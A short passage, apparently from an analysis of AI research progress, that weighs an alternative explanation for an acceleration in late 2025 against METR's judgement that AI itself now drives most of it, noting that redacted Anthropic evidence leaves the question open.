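The explanation is compatible with METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025, but not with its judgement that AI now causes most of the acceleration. METR based that judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so the public index is not yet enough to show whether the explanation or METR's judgement is right. A second increase in OpenAI's pace, with no comparable change in training methods or experiment compute, would support METR's judgement.
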